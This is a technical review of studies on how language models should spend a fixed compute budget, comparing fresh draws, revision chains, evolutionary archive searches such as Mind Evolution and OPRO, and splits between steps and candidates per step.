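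Another archive method, OpenEvolve, did no better. In separate runs with 50 public cases and slightly more lenient scoring, it scored 1,411, compared with 1,618 for independent refinement and 1,605 for FlashEvolve.

Starting from the best program brought no clear benefit. In a test with five runs of each version, attempts that began with the best program scored 41 points higher than those that began with the problem statement, but the test could detect only differences of about 47 points or more. The lead over best-of-N seems to come from revising programs at all, rather than from passing on the best one.

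Keeping the best program so far can leave a search stuck. On one problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of its 18 runs. In each of those nine, the first program it kept passed no public tests. Later programs that also passed none tied with it and couldn't replace it, so every attempt to improve the "best" program started from the same broken code.

The single chain, which revises one program until the money runs out, scored 1,458 points. Its 32-point lead over best-of-N is too small to detect with three runs per method, which can distinguish differences of about 61 points. Independent refinement did much better, making about nine fresh starts per problem and revising each program up to five times. With 50 public cases, the single chain did relatively better, and the differences among the four refinement methods were too small to distinguish. These results are good evidence for combining fresh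 starts with revision, but weaker evidence for the single chain.

The advantage over best-of-N may also be smaller on other problems and with other models. The researchers developed FlashEvolve on ten of the 40 problems, where it led best-of-N by 260 points, compared with 67 on the other 30. On ten newer contests, best-of-N scored slightly higher than independent refinement (75.2% against 73.2% of the best result in the experiment). With GPT-5.2, independent refinement led best-of-N by 78 points on ALE-Bench, but with Gemini 3 Flash it led by only 25, which could be due to chance.

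Comparing the methods at equal dollar cost instead of equal tokens would have favoured revision more. On a ten-problem subset, best-of-N cost $6.11 per problem and FlashEvolve cost $4.40 for the same number of tokens, presumably because best-of-N used more output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

Detailed feedback made individual repairs more likely. When independent refinement received full test results, the next revision made 52% of partly failing programs fully valid, compared with 36% when it received only the total score and the number of valid cases. Final scores were also 13 to 42 points lower with reduced feedback, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

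### What archive searches gain from their tokens

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three archive methods on five optimisation tasks with GPT-5-mini. Writing a program from the archive took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while a fresh draw from the task description alone took between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, a program written from the archive took nearly six times as many tokens as a fresh one, so studies that give both methods the same number of programs give fresh draws only about a sixth as many tokens.

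With the same number of tokens, the archive methods beat fresh draws by 5% or less in 11 of 15 comparisons and were slightly behind in one. They won the other three by 23% to 28%, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points arranged so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that making many small improvements to a good solution helps on this problem, while a fresh attempt is almost as good on the other four.

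They also argue that the usual way of counting often creates the apparent advantage of evolution, but their figures support a weaker claim. Comparing the two methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs lowered the average ratio of their scores only from 1.09 to 1.07. The extra fresh draws added little because the best score had nearly stopped rising. Doubling the number of fresh draws at the end of the range improved it by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task.

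The largest correction was for a scoring error, not for token use. On a scheduling task, one method appeared to beat fresh draws by a factor of five, but the scorer had accepted a winning program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Without such programs, the method's lead was 2%.

The archive methods were still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger budget might favour them. The gain from evolution at equal cost also depended on the model. On three of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 30% on average, and over 50% on one where GPT-5-mini had gained almost nothing.

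The two studies are easy to reconcile. Both find that large archives make revisions resource-intensive and bring modest gains on most tasks. Xu and colleagues got their better results from prompts with at most two earlier programs, which Oved and colleagues did not test.

### Revision across mathematics, code and agent tasks

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with fresh draws on a wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks of four kinds. Five inexpensive reasoning models first answered each task once. They could then use up to two or four times that answer's token allowance.

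In the revision protocol, the model criticised its answer and, if it didn't approve the answer, wrote a new one. In the smaller parallel protocol, it wrote two answers and a simple rule chose between them. In the larger one, it wrote three and judged them itself. On the agent tasks, actions change files or accounts and the model can't start over, so in the parallel protocols it drafted two or four plans and carried out only one. In the revision protocol, it reviewed its progress after every two turns.

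The table shows the average change from a single answer, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Parallel, up to 2× | Parallel, up to 4× | Revision, up to 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (60) | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming (100) | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Workflows in apps (160) | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The revision and parallel columns are not directly comparable because they cover different models. Only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B had enough room in their prompts for the revision protocol, while the parallel columns average five models, or three on command-line tasks. The budgets are also caps, and actual spending was often far lower. In mathematics, DeepSeek solved 48 of 60 problems with revision and 47 with two draws, each at about $0.10 per task. With three draws and a judge, it solved 52 at $0.18 per task.

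Revision rarely changed whether an answer was correct. Across mathematics and programming, the two models began with 68 wrong answers and 252 right ones. Revision corrected two of the wrong answers and lost two of the right ones. One correction replaced an empty answer, and one loss occurred because the critique ran out of tokens and the system submitted nothing. That leaves one wrong answer rewritten correctly and one right answer rewritten incorrectly in 320 attempts.

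Qwen solved 31 of 60 mathematics problems with a single answer. When it drew three answers per problem, at least one was right on 38 problems, but Qwen chose which one to submit and picked a right one on only 30. The extra draws therefore did not improve its results, though a reliable checker would have made them worthwhile.

The 8.6-point loss in programming is mostly an artifact of the experimental set-up. Together, the five models lost 61 tasks that they had solved with a single answer, and in 56 of these (92%) the judging stage produced no valid choice. When Yang and colleagues reanalysed the same programs and submitted the first non-empty one whenever judging failed, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points. Choosing by the public test examples instead raised the gain to 6.8 points and used less compute, because it needed no judge.

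The agent tasks are the closest to planning, but they provide the least evidence on whether revising a plan is better than drafting another. DeepSeek completed 78 of 160 workflows normally, 82 after choosing between two plans, and 55 when it kept reviewing its progress. The drop to 55 is large enough to be convincing, but the model did those reviews while it was already acting, which is different from revising a plan beforehand. The average for the parallel protocols includes many runs that never got started. MiniMax M2.5 failed at the planning or selection stage in 159 of 160 workflows, so its near-zero score is almost no evidence about the quality of its plans.

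### Why chains of answers explore less

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) investigates why parallel draws tend to outperform sequential ones. The study tested reasoning models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B, on 30 competition mathematics questions and 167 programming problems. With the same number of solutions, parallel draws did better in both areas.

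The first of three explanations tested was that parallel draws do better because a vote or some other method selects among their answers. Giving chains the same selection method narrowed the gap in programming but didn't close it. Chains still trailed even with a perfect judge, which would return any correct answer in the chain, so they must have produced a correct answer to fewer of the questions.

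Long prompts could also have made the model worse, so the researchers tested this by putting up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of problems without the extra code and 63.2% with all 32,000 tokens, so length alone did not reduce its performance.

The most likely remaining cause was a lack of exploration. Programs from the same chain resembled each other more than separately drawn programs did. On one measure of similarity, where identical texts score 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.96 in chains and 0.88 when drawn separately. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, although the same test kept failing. Models also wrote much less reasoning once they could see an earlier solution. In chains that kept all earlier solutions in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually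 wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning per solution.

The researchers also found attention patterns in Qwen3-14B, of a kind associated with copying, that linked each new solution to matching passages in the earlier ones. These patterns appeared whether the earlier solutions were right or wrong. They fit the other evidence but don't prove that copying caused the lower scores.

Better feedback closed much of the gap. When a program in a chain failed, the researchers supplied errors from the public tests and the normally hidden ones. Chains then caught up with parallel draws for Gemini 2.5 Flash and one of two smaller models. Users rarely have such complete tests for code, but a planning task may have a checker that covers every rule. Mind Evolution outperformed best-of-N on travel tasks under similar conditions.

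Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions but not the compute used. The models thought less when revising in chains, so the chains may have used fewer output tokens, and some of the advantage of parallel draws could come from extra thinking. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) addresses this by matching the number of generated tokens. For two open reasoning models, QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, parallel draws still raised coverage much more than repeated revision did.

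### Revision inside a single answer

Reasoning models review their work before answering, so a fresh draw from one already includes some revision. The model may notice a mistake, write "wait" and try another method. Gu and colleagues distinguish this from a chain of complete solutions, in which the model finishes an answer and is then asked for another.

A model revising a plan within one answer can see all the working it has written so far, including methods it has abandoned. Between answers, many systems delete the working because it is long, while Gemini 2.5 replaces it with a summary. The next prompt may therefore contain a finished plan without the reasons for rejecting the alternatives, and a model asked to revise that plan could easily repeat a search it has already made.

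Internal revision also leaves less for an outer loop to correct. In SELF-POT's programming tasks, the model could run its program on public examples and fix it within a single answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 tasks this way, so another round of revision could gain at most one. But longer thinking eventually stops helping, and the model may keep using its first approach. A fresh draw gives it another chance to try a different one.

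### When earlier answers could help

Not every chain has to preserve bad ideas. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a chain can beat parallel draws if it keeps only high-scoring answers in the prompt. They call the method reward-filtered sequential best-of-N. It works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, and a separate scoring model gives it a score.
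2. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the answer goes into the next prompt. Otherwise it stays out.
3. After N answers, the method returns the one with the highest score.

The theory treats a language model as a mixture of writers with different styles. Each fresh draw first picks a style at random and then an answer in that style. Earlier answers in the prompt change the odds of each style:

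chance of answer a = sum over styles of (chance of the style, given the prompt) × (chance that the style produces a)

For example, suppose the model has a careful style that solves a problem 40% of the time and a hasty one that solves it 2% of the time, and that it uses the careful style in only 10% of fresh draws. A fresh draw then succeeds 5.8% of the time. Now suppose the careful style is ten times as likely as the hasty one to produce a promising but imperfect answer. With one such answer in the prompt, the chance that the model uses the careful style rises from 10% to 53%, and the chance of success rises to 22%. With two, the chance of success is about 37%. Best-of-N doesn't get this benefit, because every draw starts from the original mixture.

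The result for the number of answers needed has two cases. Let M be roughly the number that best-of-N needs, M\* the number needed if the model always used the best style, and n̄ the expected number of draws needed to collect enough high-scoring examples. If M is no larger than n̄, the problem is easy enough that filtering saves nothing. If M is larger, the method needs about

M\* + √(n̄ × (M − M\*))

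answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. With M = 10,000, M\* = 100 and n̄ = 100, this comes to about 1,100 answers, roughly a ninth of what best-of-N needs.

The proof depends on the strong assumptions that the model updates its odds exactly as probability theory requires and that high-scoring answers come more often from the best style than from any other. If the scoring model is wrong, the loop can fill the prompt with bad examples and reinforce its own mistakes. The method also needs graded scores, because if answers are marked only right or wrong, the loop has nothing to keep until it finds a right answer, which ends the search.

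Yu and colleagues tested the method on two small Qwen3 models and five sets of mathematics and science questions, where it generally beat both best-of-N and a chain that kept every recent answer. On three of the five sets, the other methods gradually caught up as the number of answers grew. On one mathematics set, thresholds between 0.93 and 0.97 worked equally well, but accuracy fell at 0.90, which admitted poor answers, and at 0.99, which rejected most answers. The comparison used equal numbers of answers, so it did not count the extra processing of up to three earlier answers in each prompt.

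On a 500-problem mathematics set, Yu and colleagues found that the unfiltered chain did slightly worse than best-of-N on the easier levels but substantially better on the hardest two. Snell and colleagues had instead found pure revision best on easy questions. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies define difficulty. Yu and colleagues used the levels published with the problems, while Snell and colleagues used their own model's success rate. A problem at the highest published level could still be fairly easy for Qwen3-4B, a much newer model than PaLM 2. The training also differed, since only the PaLM model had learned to edit wrong answers.

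## Dividing the budget between steps and candidates per step

In the program-search tests, the best method mixed fresh starts with short chains of revisions. Using such a mixture requires choosing its proportions. T steps with K candidates each produce T × K candidates, so under a fixed budget, more candidates per step means fewer steps.

Extra steps let later plans use feedback on earlier ones. Extra candidates within a step widen the search and can run at the same time, but they all start from the same information, so feedback on the first can't improve the fifth.

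### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a loop always keeps the best plan so far, and each new candidate has a 20% chance of removing one error from it. A step makes progress if at least one of its K candidates succeeds. If the plan has plenty of errors left, the expected number removed is

T × (1 − 0.8^K)

With a budget of 40 candidates, this gives:

| Candidates per step (K) | Steps (T) | Errors removed on average |
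|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.0 |

Generating one candidate per step removes the most errors because the loop keeps every successful fix. With five candidates per step, two may each fix a different error, but the loop keeps only one candidate. A loop can recover some of the lost fixes by showing the model several good plans at once and prompting it to combine them.

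The ranking changes if time is the limit. After eight steps, the loop with five candidates per step has removed 5.4 errors on average, compared with 1.6 for the loop with one candidate per step.

The calculation also assumes that the 20% chance never changes, but real chains can get stuck. If 30% of first plans contain a fault that the model can't fix by revising, a single chain has a 30% chance of wasting its whole budget. Four separate chains have less than a 1% chance of all getting stuck, although each gets only a quarter of the steps. Running several chains therefore partly protects against a bad start, and how many to run depends on how often chains get stuck.

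### Mind Evolution's procedure

Mind Evolution, from January 2025, combines width and depth. By default, it can write up to 800 plans per task: 10 generations, each with 4 islands, 5 conversations per island and 4 turns per conversation. An island is a separate population of plans. A conversation is a short chain in which the model alternates between the roles of critic and author. The procedure of Lee and colleagues works as follows:

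1. In the first generation, each conversation starts from the task alone. The model writes a plan and revises it three times, using the checker's report each time. Five conversations give each island 20 plans.
2. In later generations, each conversation draws up to five earlier plans from its island, with a preference for high scores. The model writes a new plan based on them and revises it three times. On average, one conversation in six draws no earlier plans and starts afresh.
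3. The program adds the new plans to the island and removes duplicates. Older plans stay available.
4. When an island has finished its generation, the program copies its five best plans to the next island. The last island sends its copies to the first.
5. Every three generations, the program clears the two islands with the lowest average scores and refills them with strong plans from the whole population.
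6. The search ends at the first valid plan or after ten generations.

Because the islands run one at a time, a full search needs 160 sequential turns (10 × 4 × 4), with five conversations running in parallel. That is twice as many as in the same study's 80-turn revision chains, so Mind Evolution could be slower than the chains on a task it fails to solve. On most tasks it finishes much earlier.

### Mind Evolution against fresh draws and long chains

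Lee and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to compare Mind Evolution, best-of-N and a set of ten revision chains, with a limit of 800 candidates for each method. They stopped each chain at 80 turns because they rarely saw improvement after that. The table gives success rates on the validation tasks and the average cost per task at October 2024 prices.

| Task | One plan | Best-of-N | Revision chains | Mind Evolution |
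|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 5.6% | 55.6% ($0.47) | 82.8% ($2.75) | 95.6% ($0.29) |
| Natural Plan, trips | 20.6% | 77.2% ($0.10) | 74.4% ($3.23) | 96.2% ($0.17) |
| Natural Plan, meetings | 20.8% | 69.4% ($0.39) | 62.0% ($2.53) | 85.0% ($0.52) |

The chains easily beat best-of-N on TravelPlanner but lost on the other two tasks. They solved 9 fewer of the 320 trip problems, a difference that could be due to chance, and 37 fewer of the 500 meeting problems.

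The chains did better where a single draw rarely succeeds, as one would expect from the break-even condition for revisions. A fourth task, StegPoet, fits the same pattern. The model must hide a coded message in a poem or story. Gemini 1.5 Flash never managed this in one try, and best-of-N solved 1 of 101 problems, while the chains solved 20 and Mind Evolution solved 47. With only four tasks, though, the pattern could have other causes. For instance, TravelPlanner also has the unstated rules that only feedback reveals.

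Mind Evolution had the highest success rate on every task, but it was cheaper than best-of-N only on TravelPlanner. On Trip Planning, it cost seven cents more per problem, enough to pay for roughly 800 more draws on each trip that best-of-N had failed to solve. Those draws would probably have closed some of the 19-point gap in success rate, but hardly all of it, because 800 draws had already failed on each of those trips.

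Lee and colleagues also ran a second search on the unsolved problems with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model. This raised success to 100% on TravelPlanner and trip planning and to 98.4% on meeting planning. Only 8 of 180 TravelPlanner tasks needed the second search, so it added an average of about two cents per task. For the few hardest problems, switching models may be a better use of money than dividing the budget differently between steps and candidates.

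These results come from models much weaker at planning than today's. Gemini 3 Flash now solves most of the trip and meeting problems with a single plan, so repeating the comparison would require harder ones.

### Direct tests of the split

Lee and colleagues tested the split by varying the number of conversations and generations on ten-city trips, the longest in the benchmark.

| Conversations per island | Generations | Maximum number of plans | Solved |
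|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 800 | 82.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 800 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 13 | 832 | 85.0% |

The researchers conclude that deeper search helps, as long as each generation still explores broadly, but the evidence is thin. The 320 validation trips cover eight lengths, from three to ten cities, so probably about 40 of them had ten cities. If so, the three versions solved 33, 35 and 34 of those, and a second run could easily change the order. It is safer to conclude that halving or doubling the number of generations made little difference.

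The earliest test of this kind used OPRO, a method introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). OPRO shows a model the 20 best solutions so far, with their scores, and asks for a better one. In this test, the solutions were short instructions, such as "Let's think step by step", for a second model to follow when answering questions. The researchers compared 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instructions per step while keeping the total number constant, so a run with eight per step had 200 steps and a run with four had 400. Eight per step did best overall on the two tasks, school mathematics and questions about sport.

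The argument against generating one candidate per step was that it made the search unstable, because small changes in wording had large effects on accuracy. "Let's think step by step" led to 71.8% accuracy on the mathematics questions, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" led to 49.4%. If the first few instructions are bad, they fill the prompt and mislead the model in later steps. Generating several candidates per step makes this less likely. With 16 per step, however, the model had too few steps to build on what it had found.

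OPRO's results also show that a single wide step can do poorly. When the model wrote 50 mathematics instructions at once, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 64.4% on the sample questions. At its fifth step, after about 40 candidates, the loop found an instruction that scored 78.2%. On the sports questions, writing 50 at once reached 84.0%, while the loop reached 88.0% at step 4.

The number of steps worth running can depend heavily on the size of the problem. OPRO was also tested on finding the shortest route through a set of points, with up to eight new routes per step and five problems of each size. GPT-4 found the shortest route on all five 10-point problems, in 9.6 steps on average. It succeeded on four of the 15-point problems, in an average of 58.5 steps, and on two of the 20-point problems, in an average of 195.5. It solved none of the 50-point problems, where its routes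 were 11% too long on average. A simple conventional method did slightly better than GPT-4 on the 20-point and 50-point problems.

Later tests of candidates per step are rare. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that OPRO's success depends strongly on the model and that smaller models have trouble using long histories. A small model may therefore benefit less from extra steps, at least if every earlier solution stays in the prompt. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) varied a related quantity, the number of worked examples used for each revision of a prompt. Using more examples did not reliably improve results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best number per revision was one on a film-recommendation task, three on a geometry task and five on a task about causes.

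### A few long runs or many short ones

A budget can also be divided among separate runs that never exchange plans. Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM examined this choice in *Evolution or Illusion?* (September 2026). They used GPT-5-mini to run each of three archive methods (EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five optimisation tasks. Each run had 200 iterations, with one new program per iteration. These appear to be the same 600 runs as in their comparison of token costs.

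From these records they estimated the result of every smaller budget, such as 5 runs of 160 iterations, without running anything again. The calculation has three parts:

1. For each of the 40 runs, find the best score up to iteration t.
2. Consider every possible group of k runs out of the 40, and take the highest of these scores in each group.
3. Average the results over all the groups.

For example, suppose there are four runs, with best scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 after t iterations. There are six possible pairs. Their highest scores are 2, 3, 3, 10, 10 and 10, so the expected best score of two runs is 38/6, or about 6.3. The expected best score is 4 for one run and 10 for all four.

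There is no need to list every group, because the average has an exact formula. Sort the 40 scores from lowest to highest as M₁ to M₄₀, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected best score of k runs is

sum over j from k to 40 of M_j × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k)

The fraction is the chance that the run with score M_j is the best of a random group of k.

The table shows the best split of about 800 programs, a tenth of the full budget, for the three computer-systems tasks. Each entry gives the number of runs and the iterations per run. The tasks are placing language models on servers (PRISM), planning cheap routes for copying data between data centres (Cloudcast), and ordering database transactions.

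| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| Cloudcast | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

Oved and colleagues stress how much the best split varies. Their example is PRISM, where EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones, though the split barely changed either system's score. A single full run of OpenEvolve scored 26.240 on average and the best of forty short runs scored 26.256, a difference of less than 0.1%. The difference for EvoX was even smaller.

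The two scheduling entries with short runs are doubtful too, because that task's scorer accepted programs that left out transactions. In the other six cases, the best split was four to seven runs of more than 100 iterations each. With a budget of 800 programs, a handful of long runs was therefore usually a good choice for these methods, which is more useful guidance than the paper's general message suggests.

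With the full budget of 8,000 programs, some methods stopped improving early. EvoX reached its best PRISM score within 60 iterations, and AdaEvolve reached its best Cloudcast score within 83. In most other cases, improvement continued for 134 to 171 iterations. Because each run keeps its best score, adding runs or iterations can't lower the expected best, so these figures only show where extra iterations stopped helping.

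They also depend heavily on luck. When k is 40, there is only one possible group, so the expected best is the highest score that any run reached, and the last useful iteration is the one at which that single run found its best program.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX was last with one run and first with forty:

| Cloudcast score (thousandths) | 1 run | 40 runs |
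|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

The ranking of two methods can change with the number of runs when one of them is usually mediocre and occasionally excellent. Suppose method A always scores 5, while method B scores 9 in one run out of ten and 3 in the rest. A is the better choice for a single run, since B averages only 3.6. If the best of ten runs is kept, B averages 6.9, because it has a 65% chance of at least one excellent run.

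The other reversals are less convincing. On the Heilbronn problem, EvoX overtook AdaEvolve by less than 1%. On transaction scheduling, OpenEvolve overtook EvoX with forty runs, but OpenEvolve's best program skipped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload, while EvoX scheduled all of them. AdaEvolve ranked first on that task for any number of runs because of two runs that skipped nearly every transaction. If those two had similar scores, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

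The study by Oved and colleagues makes a good case against judging a method by one run. When they repeatedly resampled the runs, adding runs made the ranking of methods steadily more reliable, while adding iterations corrected it only late. They have no way to predict the best split between runs and iterations in advance. Finding it took 8,000 programs per method and task, far more than most people would save by knowing it.

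### Large batches

Trying many candidates per step makes most sense when each takes a long time to test. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the candidates were research ideas, and testing one meant training a model. One task was to speed up the training of a small language model, with 25 minutes of training per idea. The search went through ten batches of 80 ideas. With enough chips to test a whole batch at once, the training would take a little over four hours in total, compared with about two weeks if the 800 ideas were tested one after another.

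After the first batch, half of the ideas came from prompts with instructions to write variants that combined earlier successes. The other half came from prompts with a random selection of earlier ideas and instructions to propose something completely different. The share of variants grew in later batches. A language model also turned each idea into code, so some good ideas may have failed because of bad code.

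Using GPT-5, Si and colleagues compared the first three batches of a search with feedback to 80, 160 and 240 fresh ideas. Both searches began at about the same level, but the one with feedback was clearly ahead from the second batch onwards. This is evidence that even very wide steps can pass on useful information, although the comparison covers only one model, one task and three batches.

The number of batches worth running depended on the model. The second task, run in batches of 50, was to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4% by its third batch and found nothing better in the remaining seven. It had discovered that a simpler training formula worked well and spent the later batches adjusting the formula's settings. GPT-5 also levelled off early. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving and found its best recipe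 for training the language model in the last of its ten batches. That recipe cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the best human entry in a public contest took 2.1 minutes.

Another design generates many candidates in the first step and fewer in each later step. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) used it in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Claude Haiku 4.5 first wrote 16 programs from the task description. It then made 12 rounds of four revisions, each based on one of the four best programs so far, for a total of 64 programs. They compared these with 64 programs written from the description alone.

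The wide first step makes some sense. No feedback exists yet, so writing the first 16 programs together has no disadvantage, and it provides several starting points to choose from in later rounds.

On new test data, revision achieved 32.1% of the possible gain and fresh programs achieved 16.3%, where 0% is the score of a simple fixed rule and 100% is the score of a program with perfect knowledge of the network's condition. Results varied widely between the ten searches with each method, so revision's advantage is barely larger than chance would explain. The researchers gave both methods the same number of programs but did not match the number of tokens, and revision prompts are longer. They tested only one split, 16 programs and then 12 rounds of four, which may be far from the best.

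The starting point mattered more than the choice between revising and starting afresh. When the search also had the simple fixed rule to build on, it achieved 51.0% of the possible gain. With a rule written by an expert, it achieved 64.9%, compared with 58.9% for the expert's rule unchanged. Part of this benefit came from extra information, since the fixed rule contained facts about the network that the task description left out. However, a better starting score did not always lead to a better result. A 40-line program with a score of 0.204 led to better final programs than a 134-line one with a score of 0.297, possibly because long programs are harder to revise.

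A large batch can also produce more feedback than the next prompt uses. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) studied searches for reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour while it learns. Testing one can take hours. In seven searches with a tree-based method, 77% of the 684 candidates tested neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in any later prompt.

ARBO lets the model look through the records of all earlier candidates before it writes the next batch. With MiniMax-M2.7 and 128 candidates per task, it reached an average success rate of 91.8% on ten tasks with robot hands, compared with 79.2% for the best of five other methods. The comparison counts candidates but not the computation used to read the records. This is reasonable when testing a candidate takes hours, but it would be misleading for travel plans, which a checker can test almost instantly.

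ARBO begins with a few rounds of fresh designs, then refines the best one, and returns to fresh designs after several rounds without improvement. The researchers also tested versions that only refined designs or only generated fresh ones. On a traffic-light task, the choice made no difference. On a power-grid task, where useful feedback was scarce, the version that only refined lost most of the gain. This fits the idea of width as insurance, because a bad start is harder to detect with little feedback.

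### Whether models use the budget they are told about

A system can let the model decide at each point whether to revise, start over or stop, instead of fixing the split in advance. To do this well, the model needs information about how much of the budget remains. The evidence suggests that providing this information helps a little but often isn't enough.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Without information about the budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question when it was allowed 30 and only 14.2 when it was allowed 100. It stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck.

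The researchers then added a note after each search giving the number of searches used and remaining. Accuracy rose by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. With a limit of ten searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of one set correctly with the note and 10.3% without it. The gains may not come from the counts alone, because the models also received advice on how to search when the budget was large or small.

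Stronger models can also leave much of a budget unspent, even when they are told how much remains. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation. Every system received a count of the model calls it had used and how many remained. Under "direct control", the model chose each action in a single call, with the whole history in its prompt. With GPT-5.5, this system used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls.

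The alternative was a "staged" controller, which reviews what the run has achieved, lists possible next moves, weighs them against the remaining budget and then assigns the work. It can assign several fresh attempts at once or a repair of an earlier one, so it decides during the run how to split the budget between them. The listing stage has no access to the budget, so that moves that would use much of it are at least considered. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed.

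| Model and controller | 400 calls allowed | 1,200 calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct | about 64% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5, staged | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, staged | 56.6% | 67.2% |

The staged controller used at least 89% of the larger budget, so GPT-5.5 made far more calls with it than under direct control, even though the budget was the same. Some of the 7.8-point lead may come from these extra calls. They can't explain the whole lead, because under direct control Claude Opus 4.8 roughly doubled its calls, from 376 to 768, and gained only 2.6 points. At 400 calls, Claude did worse with the staged controller because of the controller's overhead. The staged version also had a shorter prompt and used memory differently, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the stages.

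A model's skill at a task seems to be a poor guide to its skill at budgeting. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models estimate, at each point in a task, the most and least budget they would still need, and warn when they were unlikely to finish. Across four kinds of task, the correlation between a model's strength and the quality of its estimates was only about 0.35.

Lin and colleagues also found that models can learn to budget better through training. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents under limits on steps, tool calls or tokens. The prompt states the total budget at the start and the remaining budget after every turn, so the model can learn to adapt its behavior to the limit.

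No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of telling the model how many steps remain in a loop that revises complete plans. This would be easy to test by running the same loop with and without a line such as "three revisions remain". In a loop that keeps the best plan so far, a model with many steps left could try a very different route early and save small corrections for the end. It is unknown whether any current model would do this without training.

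## Showing the best plan so far and asking for different ones

A loop that shows the model its best plan so far keeps the parts that already work. In the trip to Paris, Vienna and Lisbon, the plan from step 2 had feasible flights and stays of the right length, so the model only had to fix the missed concert. If it had started from scratch, it would have had to get everything right at once.

The plan in the prompt also pulls new candidates towards itself, because models tend to copy from it, as in Gu and colleagues' chains of programs. Copying helps if the plan needs a small correction and hurts if it needs a different structure. After step 2, for example, the model might have written any of these:

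| Next candidate | What changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Enjoy Lisbon until day 3, see Paris until day 6, then finish in Vienna" | The wording | −1 |
| Lisbon (1–2), Paris (2–5), Vienna (5–8) | The dates | −3 |
| Vienna (1–3), Paris (3–6), Lisbon (6–8) | The order of the cities | 0 |

The top two candidates keep the same approach of starting in Lisbon. Someone who spends days 1 to 3 in Lisbon can't be in Vienna on day 2, so no choice of dates can make this approach work. A loop could produce dozens of different plans that start in Lisbon without solving the problem.

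### How much of the history to show

*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of prompt in a search for better programs. The table shows scores (higher is better) on the Heilbronn problem and on a routing task with pickups and deliveries in fixed time windows.

| What the prompt shows besides the task | Heilbronn | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best-of-N) | about 0.633 | 0.667 |
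| Best and latest programs | 0.899 | 0.794 |
| Full history | 0.889 | 0.878 |
| Notes, latest program and records the model looks up | 0.945 | 0.994 |

Showing the model earlier work was much better than showing it none. Showing the full history worked better than showing only the best and latest programs on deliveries, but not on Heilbronn, and it more than doubled the cost without improving the overall result.

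The last row is the researchers' own system. The model keeps notes on what it has tried and learned, and rewrites them at each step. It always sees its latest program and can look up to five older records before writing the next program. The prompt also includes the best score so far and the step that reached it, but the model can build on a different program.

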